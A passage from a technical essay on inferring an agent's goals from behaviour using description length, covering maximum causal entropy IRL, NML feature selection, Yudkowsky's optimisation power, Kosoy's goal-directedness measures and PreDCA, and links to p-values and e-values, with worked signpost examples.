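If actions have random results, the probability of a trajectory depends on chance as well as choice. Ziebart and colleagues accounted for this by multiplying the exponential by the transition probabilities. To get this formula, they had to assume that randomness has little effect on behaviour and that the partition function is the same however the chance events turn out.

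Snoswell and colleagues obtained the same formula without these assumptions. They replaced entropy with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

D(P‖q) = Σ_τ P(τ) [ ln P(τ) − ln q(τ) ],

and minimised it under the same feature constraints. Here q(τ) is the product of the environment's transition probabilities along τ, with no factor for the agent's choices. The solution is P*(τ) = q(τ) exp(θ·f(τ)) / Z(θ), where Z now also includes q.

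When q sums to one, the divergence is the average saving relative to a code for q, and the worst-case argument still applies. P* gives the same expected saving for every source with the right averages, and no other code can guarantee a larger one. At the junctions, q weights all routes equally, so normalising it gives the uniform baseline and the saving is again 10.62 bits.

The choice of baseline affects code lengths when some paths involve more decisions than others. Ziebart and colleagues give an example with three equally rewarding paths from A to B. The driver first chooses between path 3 and a road that later forks into paths 1 and 2. Since q contains no policy, each path has probability 1/3 and takes 1.58 bits to encode. Relative-entropy IRL, a closely related method, multiplies q by a baseline policy. If that policy gives both branches equal probability at every fork, path 3 takes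 one bit and each of the others takes two.

The action-by-action model gives the same unequal probabilities, which Ziebart and colleagues regard as a defect because paths with equal rewards should be equally likely. In coding terms, the disagreement is about what drivers do when they have no preference. Drivers who plan whole routes might well pick each path a third of the time, while drivers who decide at each fork would take path 3 half the time. Snoswell and colleagues note that the two methods coincide when the baseline policy is uniform and all trajectories have the same length, as they do at the junctions.

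### Causal entropy

A small gamble illustrates a further problem with the KL version. A traveller can take a road that always gives one point, or a ferry that gives two points or nothing with equal probability. Both options have the same expected reward, so the traveller's choice is no evidence about whether the reward matters. The table gives new calculations of the behaviour that three objectives predict when each point has a weight of 1.

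| Objective | Probability of ferry, no reward | Probability of ferry, with reward | Probability that the ferry pays, with reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum entropy of the whole trajectory, with the true odds fixed | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Minimum KL divergence from the transition probabilities | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.88 |
| Maximum causal entropy | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Gleave and Toyer explain the top row. The entropy of a trajectory is the entropy of the agent's choices plus the entropy of the environment's responses, so maximising it favours actions with uncertain outcomes. The ferry is attractive only because its outcome is uncertain.

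Using q as the baseline removes that attraction, but the exponential then reweights outcomes as well as choices. The KL model gives the ferry an 88 per cent chance of a good outcome, although the true chance is 50 per cent. With no reward, a ferry trip takes two bits to encode, one for the choice and one for the outcome. Under the KL code, a lucky trip takes 0.90 bits and an unlucky one 3.79. A learner who saw a lucky trip would attribute the 1.10-bit saving to the reward, although it was due entirely to luck.

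Causal entropy counts only the uncertainty in each action given what the agent knew when choosing it:

H_causal(π) = E[ −Σ_t ln π(a_t | s_t) ].

With discounting, each term is multiplied by γ^t. Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey introduced the corresponding principle in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*. The matching code encodes actions given states, so the road and the ferry each take one bit, whatever the ferry's reward.

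Maximising causal entropy under the feature constraints gives the soft policy from the previous section, in which an action's code length is V(s) − Q(s, a). The worst-case proof needs only one change. Without discounting, and with φ(s, a) for the features that a single step contributes, the expected code length of a whole journey is

E[ Σ_t ( V_t(s_t) − θ·φ(s_t, a_t) − V_{t+1}(s_{t+1}) ) ] = V_0(s_0) − θ·f̄.

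The value of the next state appears here in place of its expectation because the two are equal on average under the true transition probabilities. All the later values then cancel. As before, the result is the same for every policy with the right feature averages. The soft policy is one of them, so no other code for actions has a shorter worst case. In his thesis, *Modeling Purposeful Adaptive Behavior with the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (2010), Ziebart states this as a guarantee about worst-case predictive log-loss, which is the same as code length.

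When the environment has no chance moves, the transition entropy is zero and, as Gleave and Toyer show, maximum causal entropy reduces to the original method. They also describe how to replace the weighted sum of features with a non-linear reward, such as a neural network. This works well in their experience, but the feature-matching justification no longer applies.

### Which features to match

The argument so far takes the features as given. If the only feature is the number of left turns and the traveller turns left ten times, maximum entropy returns the uniform distribution over routes and does not identify the signposts as a relevant feature.

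Carcamo and colleagues propose choosing features by description length too, which they call the minimax entropy principle. Under their averaging, the description length of a maximum-entropy model equals its entropy, so the best features are those whose maximum-entropy model has the lowest entropy. They illustrate this with a system of three variables, each +1 or −1, whose pairs interact with strengths 3, −2 and 1. With no features, the model has 3 bits of entropy. A new calculation gives 2.12 bits when the model matches the correlation of the most strongly interacting pair, and more than 2.5 bits when it matches either of the other correlations instead. Matching the correlations of the two most strongly interacting pairs gives 1.64 bits.

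Adding the third correlation lowers the entropy by less than 0.003 bits, but the principle would still favour adding it. Pandey and Dukkipati (2012) make the general point in *Minimum Description Length Principle for Maximum Entropy Model Selection*. If one feature set contains another, the larger set never has the higher maximum entropy, so the principle can't decide how many features to use. They score each set by its NML code length instead:

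n H(p*_x) + ln Σ_y exp( −n H(p*_y) ).

Here n is the number of observations, and p*_x is the maximum-entropy distribution that matches the features of the observed data x. The sum runs over every possible data set y, and Pandey and Dukkipati call its logarithm the complexity of the feature set. If all the candidate feature sets have the same complexity, only the entropy matters, and the minimax entropy principle ranks them correctly.

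Their version for conditional models suits IRL because it assumes that sender and receiver already share some information, such as the signposts, and need to transmit only the rest, such as the turns. They applied it to the diagnoses of 38 leukaemia samples, each with measurements of 7,129 genes. The NML code for the diagnoses takes 36.1 bits without the gene data and 12.0 bits with the most useful gene. The second figure leaves out the bits needed to identify that gene, which would add another 12.8 if all genes were equally likely candidates. The total would then be about 25 bits, a saving of about 11 bits rather than 24.

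We can apply the same test to the traveller. Suppose 12 of the 20 signs point left and 8 point right, and we have two candidate features, the number of signs followed and the number of left turns. Each feature alone has a complexity of 2.65 bits, the same as for a β that may be negative, so we only need to compare their entropies. The entropy is 9.38 bits for signs followed and at least 17.6 bits for left turns, so the sign feature gives a much shorter code.

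With both features, the traveller can follow left-pointing and right-pointing signs at different rates. The complexity rises to 4.42 bits, so the second feature must reduce the entropy by more than 1.76 bits to be worth including. Whether it does depends on which two signs the traveller ignored. The figures below are new calculations, in bits.

| The two ignored signs | Entropy, signs only | Entropy, both features | NML, signs only | NML, both features |
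|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pointed left, one right | 9.38 | 9.31 | 12.03 | 13.73 |
| Both pointed left | 9.38 | 7.80 | 12.03 | 12.22 |
| Both pointed right | 9.38 | 6.49 | 12.03 | 10.91 |

Minimax entropy selects both features every time, even for a gain of 0.07 bits. NML adds the left-turn feature only when both ignored signs pointed right. Two exceptions among just eight right-pointing signs are enough to suggest a left bias, though the margin is only 1.1 bits.

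NML corrects for fitting the weights to the data, but not for inventing a feature after seeing the data. Under NML, a feature that equals 1 only for the traveller's exact route gives a code 11 bits shorter than the sign feature does, but naming it takes 20 bits, as it does for the exact-route reward. The comparison is fair only if the candidate features were fixed in advance or the total includes the bits that name the feature.

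## Counting the fraction of policies that do at least as well

The Boltzmann and maximum-entropy codes depend on how much more one policy earns than another. The fraction score g depends only on how a reward ranks the policies. It is minus the logarithm of the ξ-probability that a policy does at least as well as the observed one:

g(π | R) = −log₂ Pr_{π′∼ξ} [ J_R(π′) ≥ J_R(π) ].

A policy in the top half scores at least one bit, and a policy in the top thousandth scores about ten. In the junction example, one route follows all 20 signs, 20 routes follow 19 and 190 routes follow 18, so 211 of the 2^20 routes do at least as well as the traveller's under the signpost reward. If ξ is uniform, g is 12.28 bits for the signpost reward, zero for the constant reward, because every route ties, and 20 bits for the exact-route reward.

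g has no β to fit and doesn't depend on the units of reward. Awarding five points per sign instead of one leaves g at 12.28 bits, and so does any other reward that rises with the number of signs followed. But g doesn't measure how far a route falls short of the best return. A route that narrowly misses it gets the same score as one that misses it by a wide margin, if equally many routes do at least as well. For this route, g exceeds the largest Boltzmann saving, 10.62 bits, as it must under any reward, but g isn't a code length.

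A high score is still unlikely to arise by chance, just as a code fixed in advance is unlikely to produce a large saving by chance. If someone fixes the reward and then draws a policy from ξ, the probability that the policy scores t bits or more is at most 2^(−t).

### Optimisation power

The score goes back to a proposal by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) for measuring how strongly a process steers the world towards preferred outcomes. In *Measuring Optimization Power*, he counts the outcomes that rank at least as high as the one that occurred, divides by the number of possible outcomes, and converts the fraction into bits. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) gives the example of someone who achieves the second-best of eight outcomes. The fraction is 2/8, or two bits of optimisation power.

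An outcome can be good by luck, so its score can differ from that of the policy that produced it. The traveller from earlier can take a road worth one point or a ferry that gives two points or nothing with equal probability. A traveller who chooses at random gets two points a quarter of the time, so a lucky ferry trip scores two bits as an outcome. The policy of taking the ferry scores zero, because the road has the same expected return. Yudkowsky also mentions scoring plans, by how improbably high their expected utility is relative to a measure over all possible plans.

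He connects the idea to minimum message length, a close relative of MDL. Stating what a mind wants and how powerful it is should shorten the total description of later events. If it doesn't, treating the system as an optimiser has no predictive benefit. If a coin always lands heads, saying that it "wants" to land heads adds nothing to saying that it always does.

One commenter on the post compared the measure to a p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. If every nearby optimiser would achieve at least 100 bits, a ten-bit outcome is evidence against an optimiser, even though chance alone would produce an outcome that good only once in 1,024 tries. A small fraction is therefore evidence for a goal only if an agent with that goal would have been likely to behave as observed.

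### Kosoy's definitions

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of AI alignment, approached the matter in 2020 from a problem familiar in IRL. Any policy is optimal for some reward, or for some belief about the environment, so optimality alone can't separate goal-directed behaviour from the rest. Her definition compares descriptions. A policy π has goal-directed intelligence of at least g bits if there are a utility function U and a prior ζ over environments such that every policy π′ that does at least as well as π satisfies

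K(π′) ≥ K(U) + D_KL(ζ₀‖ζ) + g.

Here K is Kolmogorov complexity and ζ₀ is the Solomonoff prior, which gives more weight to environments with shorter programs. The divergence term penalizes beliefs that depart from ζ₀. A policy qualifies if every policy that does at least as well needs a longer description than the original policy's goal and beliefs. In standard IRL the environment is known, so the divergence term drops out, leaving the complexity of the simplest policy that does at least as well, minus K(U).

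Kosoy observed that for a fixed U and ζ this is essentially Yudkowsky's measure, with policies as the outcomes and 2^(−complexity) as the weight on each. The fraction appears explicitly in infra-Bayesian physicalism, a theory that she and Alexander Appel published in 2021 about agents that belong to the world they reason about. In that theory the agent is a program G, and G* is the policy it implements. Let L(π) be the expected loss if the program followed policy π instead. Leaving out the symbols for the agent's prior and source code, Definition 1.6 reads

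g = −log Pr_{π∼ξ} [ L(π) ≤ L(G*) ].

If the loss is minus the return in a known environment, this is the fraction score. Kosoy and Appel suggest a simplicity prior for ξ. Their loss can also depend on the program itself, as it would for an agent that cares about its own happiness rather than Alice's. Two programs with the same policy can then have different scores.

In 2022 Kosoy used the score to infer goals in PreDCA (Precursor Detection, Classification and Assistance), a proposal for an AI that works out what its user wants and pursues it. The probability that an agent has utility function U is

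Pr[U] ∝ 2^(−K(U)) / Pr_{π∼ξ} [ π does at least as well as the agent under U ].

In logarithmic form, the rule ranks utility functions by g − K(U). K(U) is the description length of the hypothesis, as in a two-part code, and g takes the place of the length the hypothesis would save in encoding the data. Without K(U), even a table could score highly, under a utility function that rewards being exactly that table.

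A short new derivation gives a statistical reason for subtracting K(U) as well. For any single U, a policy drawn from ξ has a probability of at most 2^(−t−K(U)) of scoring g ≥ t + K(U). By the Kraft inequality, the numbers 2^(−K(U)) add up to at most one, so the probability that at least one utility function reaches g − K(U) ≥ t is at most 2^(−t), however long the learner searches for one after seeing the behaviour.

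If the signpost reward and the constant reward take equally many bits to state, PreDCA's rule with a uniform ξ favours the signpost reward by about 5,000 to one. But when two goals fit behaviour equally well and the right one takes more bits to state, the rule favours the wrong one. One critic compared happiness, measured as certain chemical states of the brain, with what people would value if they were much wiser. Ordinary human behaviour may serve both goals about equally well. The second probably takes more bits to state, so the rule would favour the first, under which keeping brains in vats could count as success.

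### The simplest good policy and all of them together

Kosoy's 2020 definition uses the simplest policy that does at least as well, while the later definition adds up the weights ξ(π) of all such policies. If ξ(π) is proportional to 2^(−K(π)), the fraction version can't exceed the complexity version by more than a constant, for the same reason that a mixture code is never longer than the two-part code with the same weights.

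The fraction version, g, is smaller than the code length of the simplest policy in D by an amount that depends on ξ. Suppose ξ first draws the number of followed signs, from 0 to 20 with equal probability, and then draws a route at random from those with that number. This "patterned" ξ corresponds to the code that described the traveller's route in 11.96 bits. The simplest policy in D follows every sign and takes log₂ 21, or 4.39 bits. D also contains the routes with 18 and 19 followed signs, so its total probability is 3/21 and g is 2.81 bits, which leaves a gap of 1.58 bits. Under a uniform ξ, every route takes 20 bits and the gap is 7.72 bits.

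Could the gap be enormous under a simplicity prior? Epstein and Levin (2011), in *Sets Have Simple Members*, begin with this worry. Each simple object has a higher universal probability than any complicated one, but the complicated objects in a set might outweigh the simple ones in total. Their theorem rules this out for every set that one could expect to meet:

min_{x∈D} K(x) ≲ −log₂ M(D) + I(D : H).

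M(D) is the total universal probability of the members of D, where each member x has a probability of about 2^(−K(x)). H is the halting sequence, an infinite record of which programs eventually stop. I(D : H) is the number of bits by which knowing H shortens the description of D. The sign ≲ omits logarithmic terms. *On the Conditional Complexity of Sets of Strings* (2019) gives these terms for finite sets as twice the complexity of the rounded value of −log₂ M(D), so they grow far more slowly than the score.

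A random list gives the idea of the proof. Suppose M(D) is 2^(−12), and someone draws 40,960 strings from the universal distribution. The list misses D with a probability of about e^(−10), or less than one in 20,000. Otherwise, some member of D is on the list, and stating its position takes 15.3 bits, not much more than 12. But a description can't refer to a random list, because the receiver doesn't have it, so Epstein and Levin construct a list that a program can generate. They take a simple distribution from which D looks like a typical draw, and choose each entry so that any set of this weight that the list misses must look atypical of that distribution. The list therefore can't miss D. Muchnik, Shen and Vyugin (2012), in *Game arguments in computability theory and algorithmic information theory*, recast the proof as a game and state the result for "stochastic" sets, those that look like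 typical draws from some simple distribution.

The exceptions involve strange rewards, such as one point for any route through 1,000 junctions that has no description shorter than 1,000 bits. Every successful policy then has a complexity of at least 1,000 bits. But most routes qualify, and their combined weight is so large that g is roughly the number of bits needed to state the number 1,000. Recognising these routes requires knowing which programs halt, so no general program could compute this reward. Epstein and Levin argue that no method can generate a set with much information about the halting sequence.

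For an ordinary reward in a computable environment, the two versions of g agree up to logarithmic terms and a constant that depends on the language. With only 20 junctions, that constant could be larger than the whole score.

### Exact copies and the choice of ξ

The exact-route reward can be encoded in 11.96 bits by specifying how many signs the traveller ignored and which ones, instead of every turn of the route. The table compares the three rewards on that basis, leaving out the few bits needed to identify the kind of reward. Its figures are new calculations.

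| Reward | Bits to state the route | g, uniform ξ | g minus those bits | g, patterned ξ | g minus those bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Signpost | 0 | 12.28 | 12.28 | 2.81 | 2.81 |
| Exact route | 11.96 | 20.00 | 8.04 | 11.96 | 0 |

Under a uniform ξ, the exact-route reward beats the constant reward by eight bits. A reward for copying a policy exactly also beats the constant reward whenever the policy is compressible enough. With N two-way choices, such a reward scores g = N and takes about K(π) bits to state, so its net score is N − K(π). If the policy compresses by a thousand bits, the exact-copy reward beats the constant reward by about a thousand bits.

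A further calculation shows that no other reward can do much better. Given a reward R and the return that the policy achieved, a program can list every policy that does at least as well. There are 2^(N−g) of them, so N − g bits are enough to pick out the observed one. This gives a description of the policy, and therefore

K(π) ≤ K(R) + K(return) + N − g + c,

where c is a constant. Rearranged, g − K(R) is at most N − K(π) + K(return) + c. Apart from constants, the exact copy falls short of this ceiling only by the bits needed to state the return. In the table the signpost reward leads by 4.24 bits, and stating how many of the 20 signs the traveller followed takes 4.39. A real goal can therefore win under a uniform ξ, but only narrowly, and the choice of programming language might reverse the result.

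A critic of PreDCA raised this problem for human behaviour. If a person takes more actions than there are bits in a full description of their brain, the rule would assign them the goal of acting exactly as a copy of that brain would. A reply in the same discussion argued that even this condition is unnecessary, because each further action adds one symbol to the reward's description while the fraction is divided by the number of available actions. But if there are k available actions, a patternless symbol takes log₂ k bits, and g also rises by log₂ k bits. The exact copy therefore gains an advantage only when a pattern in the actions lets the symbols be described in fewer bits.

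The usual answer to the objection is to weight ξ by simplicity, as Kosoy recommends. The observed policy always does at least as well as itself, so the fraction can't be smaller than ξ(π). If ξ(π) is about 2^(−K(π)), g can't exceed about K(π). The exact-copy reward reaches this limit, but describing that reward also takes about K(π) bits, so the net score is about zero. The last column of the table shows the same cancellation for the patterned ξ. Weighting by simplicity also means that a coin that always lands heads no longer counts as a very strong optimiser. A thousand heads in a row score 1,000 bits under a uniform ξ, but only the few bits needed to describe "always heads" under a simplicity prior.

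The reply added that a reward much simpler than the exact copy would achieve almost as small a fraction, because every policy that scores higher on the simpler reward than the observed policy does is too complex to have much weight. If so, the simpler reward would be preferred by a wide margin. But this doesn't follow from description length alone.

### Charging for computation

Kosoy identified the reason in 2020, when she first considered a definition based on description length. "The optimal policy for U" is itself a short description. In a known environment, a program needs only U and a general planning routine to produce that policy, so

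K(π*_U) ≤ K(U) + c.

The optimal policy for U does at least as well as any observed policy, so every fraction calculated for U includes its weight. Under a simplicity-weighted ξ, g therefore can't exceed K(U) by more than a constant for any policy and utility function, however capable the agent is. If U is much simpler than π, the fraction for U must be much larger than the fraction for the exact copy.

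A simplicity prior therefore removes the advantage of the exact-copy reward, but it also removes the advantage of the agent's actual goal. Both rewards, along with the constant reward, may have net scores near zero, with differences that depend on the programming language. A reward that the agent serves badly can still have a very negative net score.

Kosoy's first remedy was to count computation as well as description length. She represents a policy as a finite machine whose circuit is written by a program, and she charges for five things:

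- the length of the program
- the size of the circuit, which measures the time needed to act
- the memory needed to act
- the time the program takes to write the circuit
- the memory the program needs to do so

Writing the circuit corresponds to training a system, and acting corresponds to running it. A weighted total of the resources replaces K for both policies and utility functions. The total uses the logarithms of the times, so a brute-force search through 2^n possibilities counts about as much as n bits in the program.

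Suppose a longer journey has 200 junctions and ends at a gate that opens for about a thousand of the 2^200 routes. Checking whether a route opens the gate is quick, but the only way to find one that does is to try routes one after another. The traveller takes a route that opens the gate. Under plain description length, "try routes until the gate opens" is a short program, so a reward for opening the gate has a net score near zero. If computation counts, searching through about 2^190 routes adds about 190 bits, while writing a successful route into the program takes 200. Stating the reward and checking one route take far fewer bits, so the net score is close to 190 bits. The exact-copy reward gains nothing, because specifying the traveller's own route takes about as many bits as producing it.

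Commenters on Yudkowsky's post had already complained that his measure doesn't include the number of trials an optimiser needs. Kosoy's total includes the resources used in search, but someone has to choose how much weight to give each resource. She thinks that raising these weights can lower an agent's score by at most a constant. For the case of a single resource, she also suggests a second measure of intelligence, the lowest weight at which no finite machine could match the policy.

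Penalizing computation doesn't help with the traveller who follows signposts. The policy "turn where the sign points" requires no search, and its description is about as short as that of a reward for following signs. The signpost reward's net score therefore stays near zero, as it would for a clockwork traveller built to follow signs. A score near zero seems right as a measure of intelligence, but it is a limitation for a learner who wants to know what the traveller cares about, since much of what people want is easy to get.

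Kosoy later found a second remedy, which needs no penalty for computation. The Solomonoff prior is a mixture of computable environments, but no program can compute the prior itself. If an agent's beliefs ζ are close to this prior, the divergence term in her definition is small, but no program can compute the optimal policy. The short description "optimal policy for U and ζ" then no longer yields a program, so a computable policy can be far more complex than its goal and still fall short of the optimum. Standard IRL can't use this remedy, because its environment is usually a known, finite MDP, which a planner can solve. In that setting, no goal can score far above zero unless the score penalizes computation.

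### Contrived rewards and well-defined goals

The same issue led to a disagreement about Kosoy's proposal in 2020. One participant pointed to a known construction that rewards an agent only while it has done exactly what a given policy would do. Every deterministic policy is optimal for the reward built from it, and the construction adds only a small wrapper around the policy. The participant asked whether this makes everything goal-directed with almost no added description length.

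Kosoy replied that a small overhead is far too large, because in her framework the reward has to be much simpler than the policy it explains, so the overhead should be strongly negative. A contrived reward is about as complex as its policy and gives a score near zero. The interlocutor answered that a policy could never be much more complex than its reward, because the wrapper would turn any compression of the reward into a compression of the policy. Kosoy agreed that this is true of contrived rewards but said that it is not true of other rewards, which is why her framework prefers them.

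Who was right depends on how complexity is measured. Under plain description length in a known environment, the interlocutor's inequality holds for every reward, because a planner can turn any reward into its optimal policy. If computation also counts, a contrived reward is easier to act on than the gate. One can find the next action under a contrived reward by trying each option and seeing which one earns the reward, whereas no single turn reveals anything with the gate, and finding a successful route takes an enormous search.

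A high score for one reward doesn't rule out an equally high score for a very different reward. Kosoy conjectured that for sufficiently intelligent agents, two such rewards can't differ in any way that matters. In her formal version, if a policy scores high enough with respect to both (U, ζ) and a second pair (Ũ, ζ̃), then an optimal policy for the second pair should be within ε of optimal for the first. She presented this as opposed to Stuart Armstrong's thesis that nobody can deduce preferences from behaviour alone.

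The interlocutor objected that the conjecture wouldn't identify U, since two different utility functions can have the same optimal policy. Kosoy answered that the learner needs to produce behaviour that serves the unknown U, which doesn't necessarily require recovering U. Utility functions with the same optimal policies are interchangeable for that purpose, and if the observed policy is already optimal, copying it is enough. She hoped for a result about agents with limited computing power, showing that a learner with more computing power could pursue the same goal better than the agent did.

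In the same reply, she wrote that she thought her formal statement was false, though another version might work. Without such a result, a learner that optimises a high-scoring reward is not guaranteed to serve the agent's actual goal.

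## The two scores compared on the same behaviour

Under the signpost reward, the traveller's route has a fraction score g of 12.28 bits and a largest Boltzmann saving of 10.62 bits. The fraction score is at least as large as the saving for every reward, policy and baseline distribution if β ≥ 0.

### Why g is never smaller than the saving

Markov's inequality applies to any random quantity X that is never negative. If X has average m, the probability that X is at least c is at most m/c, for any positive c. Otherwise the cases in which X is at least c would alone raise the average above m.

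Draw a policy π′ from ξ and let X be exp(βJ_R(π′)). The average of X is then the partition function Z(β). Let c be exp(βJ_R(π)), the value for the observed policy. If β is positive, X reaches c exactly when π′ does at least as well as π, so

Pr_{π′∼ξ} [ J_R(π′) ≥ J_R(π) ] ≤ Z(β) / exp(βJ_R(π)).

Taking minus the base-2 logarithm of both sides reverses the inequality:

g(π | R) ≥ [ βJ_R(π) − ln Z(β) ] / ln 2.

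The right-hand side is the Boltzmann saving. Probability theorists call this argument the Chernoff bound. The bound also holds at β = 0, where the saving is zero. Because it holds for each non-negative β, it holds for the best one. It can fail if β is negative. For example, a traveller who ignores 18 of the 20 signs has a fraction score of almost zero, but a negative β would save 10.62 bits.

A similar calculation gives the exact size of the gap:

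g − saving = −log₂ E_β[ w(π′) ].

The average runs over policies π′ drawn from the Boltzmann distribution rather than from ξ. The weight w is zero for a policy that does worse than the observed one and exp(−β × excess return) for any other. At β = ln 9, a Boltzmann traveller follows exactly 18 signs with probability 0.285, 19 with probability 0.270 and all 20 with probability 0.122. Their respective weights are 1, 1/9 and 1/81, so the average is 0.317 and the gap is 1.66 bits, the difference between 12.28 and 10.62. The junction figures here and below are new calculations. The gap is small when a Boltzmann agent would quite often earn about the same return as the observed policy.

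### Many small parts or one large one

This happens when the return is a sum of many small independent parts. Cramér's theorem, a basic result about rare events from 1938, covers parts that all have the same distribution. As the number of parts grows, minus the logarithm of the probability that their average reaches a given level, divided by the number of parts, approaches the largest Boltzmann saving per part. The Chernoff bound at the best β is therefore accurate to leading order.

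The table shows this for longer journeys on which the traveller follows 90 per cent of the signs.

| Junctions | Signs followed | g, in bits | Saving at the best β, in bits | Gap, in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18 | 12.28 | 10.62 | 1.66 |
| 200 | 180 | 109.45 | 106.20 | 3.25 |
| 2,000 | 1,800 | 1,066.9 | 1,062.0 | 4.9 |

At the best β, a Boltzmann traveller's average return equals the observed return. The spread around that average grows only as the square root of the number of junctions, so the chance of a return close to the observed one shrinks slowly. The gap therefore grows by about half a bit each time the journey doubles in length, while both scores double. With any other β, the gap grows in proportion to the journey's length. With 200 junctions and β = 1, the saving is 80.8 bits, nearly 29 bits below g.

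Under the exact-route reward, the return has a single indivisible part, and the saving is far below the fraction score at any moderate β. The fraction score is 20 bits, while the saving is 3.17 bits at β = ln 9 and 7.21 bits at β = 5, and reaches 19 bits only when β is about 13.9. A learner who fixes β at a moderate value will therefore see far less evidence for this kind of goal than one who counts policies.

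### Why the fraction score is not a code

Kosoy's PreDCA rule weights each utility function by 2^(−K(U)) divided by the fraction of policies that do at least as well as the agent. Interpreted as Bayesian inference, the rule treats ξ(π)/fraction(π) as the probability of policy π given the goal, but these values add up to more than one across policies.

Suppose there are N equally likely policies and no two have the same return. The r-th best policy has a fraction of r/N and a weight of 1/r, so the weights add up to

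1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N ≈ ln N + 0.58.

For the 2^20 routes, the weights sum to 14.44. Under a pass/fail reward that a share q of policies satisfies, each passing policy has a fraction of q, so the passing policies have a total weight of 1. Each failing policy has a fraction of 1, so the failing policies add 1 − q. The sum is therefore 2 − q, which equals one only if every policy passes, as under a constant reward.

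The signpost reward lies between these cases. The one route that follows all 20 signs contributes 1 to the sum, the 20 routes that follow 19 contribute 20/21, the 190 routes that follow 18 contribute 190/211, and so on. The total is 8.05. In bits, the excess is the logarithm of the sum:

- 0 bits for the constant reward
- at most 1 bit for a pass/fail reward
- 3.01 bits for the signpost reward
- 3.85 bits for a reward without ties

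The PreDCA rule therefore favours finely graded rewards. With 20 junctions, it gives a reward without ties an unearned advantage of at least 2.85 bits over any pass/fail reward. This advantage grows slowly with the length of the journey, to 7.1 bits for 200 junctions and 9.4 bits for 1,000.

The bias is easy to exploit by adding amounts to the signpost reward so small that they only break ties. No policy's g can fall, because no lower-scoring policy overtakes it, and g rises for every policy except the last in each tied group. Across the 190 routes that follow 18 signs, the average rise is 1.07 bits. Apart from the bits needed to state the tie-breaker, the modified reward never ranks below the original under this rule, whatever the traveller does. A genuine likelihood couldn't behave like this, because a model that makes some behaviour more probable must make other behaviour less probable.

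A few bits can matter when two rewards have similar scores. Under a uniform ξ, the signpost reward scored 4.24 bits higher than the exact-route reward once the bits needed to state the route were subtracted. Normalising lowers the signpost reward's score by 3.01 bits and the exact-route reward's by 1 bit, which reduces the difference to 2.23 bits.

Random behaviour is still unlikely to score highly under a reward fixed in advance. The unnormalised score is therefore a valid test of whether behaviour is random, but it is biased when used as a likelihood to compare goals.

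### Normalising the fraction

Normalized maximum likelihood (NML) provides a way to repair the score. *Minimum Description Length Revisited* (Grünwald and Roos, 2019) calls the logarithm of NML's normalizing sum the "model complexity". To apply NML to g, we need a family of distributions for which the fraction gives the best fit.

Such a family exists. Imagine an agent that sets a minimum acceptable return c and picks a policy at random, according to ξ, from all those that reach it. The economist Herbert Simon called the habit of settling for a good enough option "satisficing". The probability of policy π is

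P(π | R, c) = ξ(π) / Pr_{π′∼ξ} [ J_R(π′) ≥ c ]

if π reaches c, and zero otherwise. Raising c concentrates the probability on fewer policies, so the best fit comes from the highest c that π still reaches, which is its own return. At that point the probability is ξ(π) divided by the fraction. The score g is therefore the saving of a satisficing model whose c the learner chose after seeing the behaviour, just as 10.62 bits is the saving of a Boltzmann model whose β the learner chose afterwards.

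Dividing by the sum over all possible routes corrects both models. The sum is 8.05 for the satisficing model and 3.65 for the Boltzmann model with β of at least 0, so the correction adds 3.01 and 1.87 bits to the code length, respectively. The table gives the results in bits for three routes under the signpost reward.

| Score | 20 signs followed | 18 signs followed | 10 signs followed |
|---|---|---|---|
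| Fraction score g (not a code) | 20.00 | 12.28 | 0.77 |
| Normalised fraction score | 16.99 | 9.27 | −2.24 |
| Boltzmann saving at the best β (not a code) | 20.00 | 10.62 | 0.00 |
| Boltzmann saving after paying for β | 18.13 | 8.75 | −1.87 |

For the traveller's route, normalisation reduces the fraction's lead from 1.66 bits to 0.52. Most of the original lead arose because the fraction could be fitted more flexibly after the route was known. The normalised fraction gives the shorter code for routes that follow 12 to 19 signs, and the Boltzmann code is shorter for perfect routes and for those that follow 11 signs or fewer. Neither code can be shorter for every route, because each code's probabilities add up to one.

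When there is more than one journey, a single poor one can greatly reduce the number of bits the satisficing model saves. Suppose the traveller follows 18 signs on each of nine journeys and only ten on another. A single value of c must be low enough to allow the worst journey, so the model saves just 0.77 bits per journey, or 7.7 bits in total. A Boltzmann model with one β saves up to 83.2 bits on the same record. The learner can avoid this problem by ranking whole records by their total return. The traveller followed 172 signs out of 200, which gives a fraction score of 86.5 bits. But the model then describes an agent that aims for a total over ten journeys rather than one that tries to do well enough on each.

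### P-values and e-values

Statisticians have studied both kinds of score under other names. Let the null hypothesis be that the traveller's policy is a random draw from ξ. *Test Martingales, Bayes Factors and p-Values* (Shafer, Shen and colleagues, 2009) describes the usual way to get a p-value, which is to choose a test statistic and find the probability, under the null hypothesis, that it is at least as large as the value observed. If the test statistic is the return, this probability is the fraction that defines g, so g is minus the logarithm of a p-value. The traveller's p-value is 211/2^20, or about 0.0002.

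The Boltzmann score corresponds to a likelihood ratio, the probability of the policy under the Boltzmann model divided by its probability under ξ:

P(π | R) / ξ(π) = exp(βJ_R(π)) / Z(β).

The average of this ratio over policies drawn from ξ is exactly one, so the ratio is an e-value. *Hypothesis Testing with E-values* (Ramdas and Wang, 2024) defines an e-value as a nonnegative statistic whose expected value under the null hypothesis is at most one. The Boltzmann saving is the base-2 logarithm of this e-value. The standard example in Shafer and colleagues tests a fair coin against one that lands heads with probability 3/4. After t tosses with k heads, the ratio is 3^k/2^t, which is the Boltzmann ratio for the junctions at β = ln 3.

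Ramdas and Wang explain both quantities as bets. A sceptic must choose β and pay one coin before the traveller sets out, and afterwards receives the e-value in coins. If the route is random, the bet at best breaks even on average, so a large payout is evidence against randomness. For the traveller's route, the bet pays 270 coins with β = 1, 1,574 with β = ln 9 and 42 with β = 5.

A p-value corresponds to a less fair game, in which the player chooses a bet after seeing the route. In this game, there is a separate contract for each number of signs, which costs one coin and breaks even on average if the route is random. The contract for "at least ten signs" would have paid the sceptic 1.70 coins, the one for "at least 18" would have paid 4,970, and the one for "at least 19" would have paid nothing. The largest payout, 4,970, is the reciprocal of the p-value. Someone who could always choose the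 best contract after seeing the route would receive 8.05 coins on average for every coin paid, even if all the routes were random. This average equals the sum of the fraction's weights.

### Converting one score into the other

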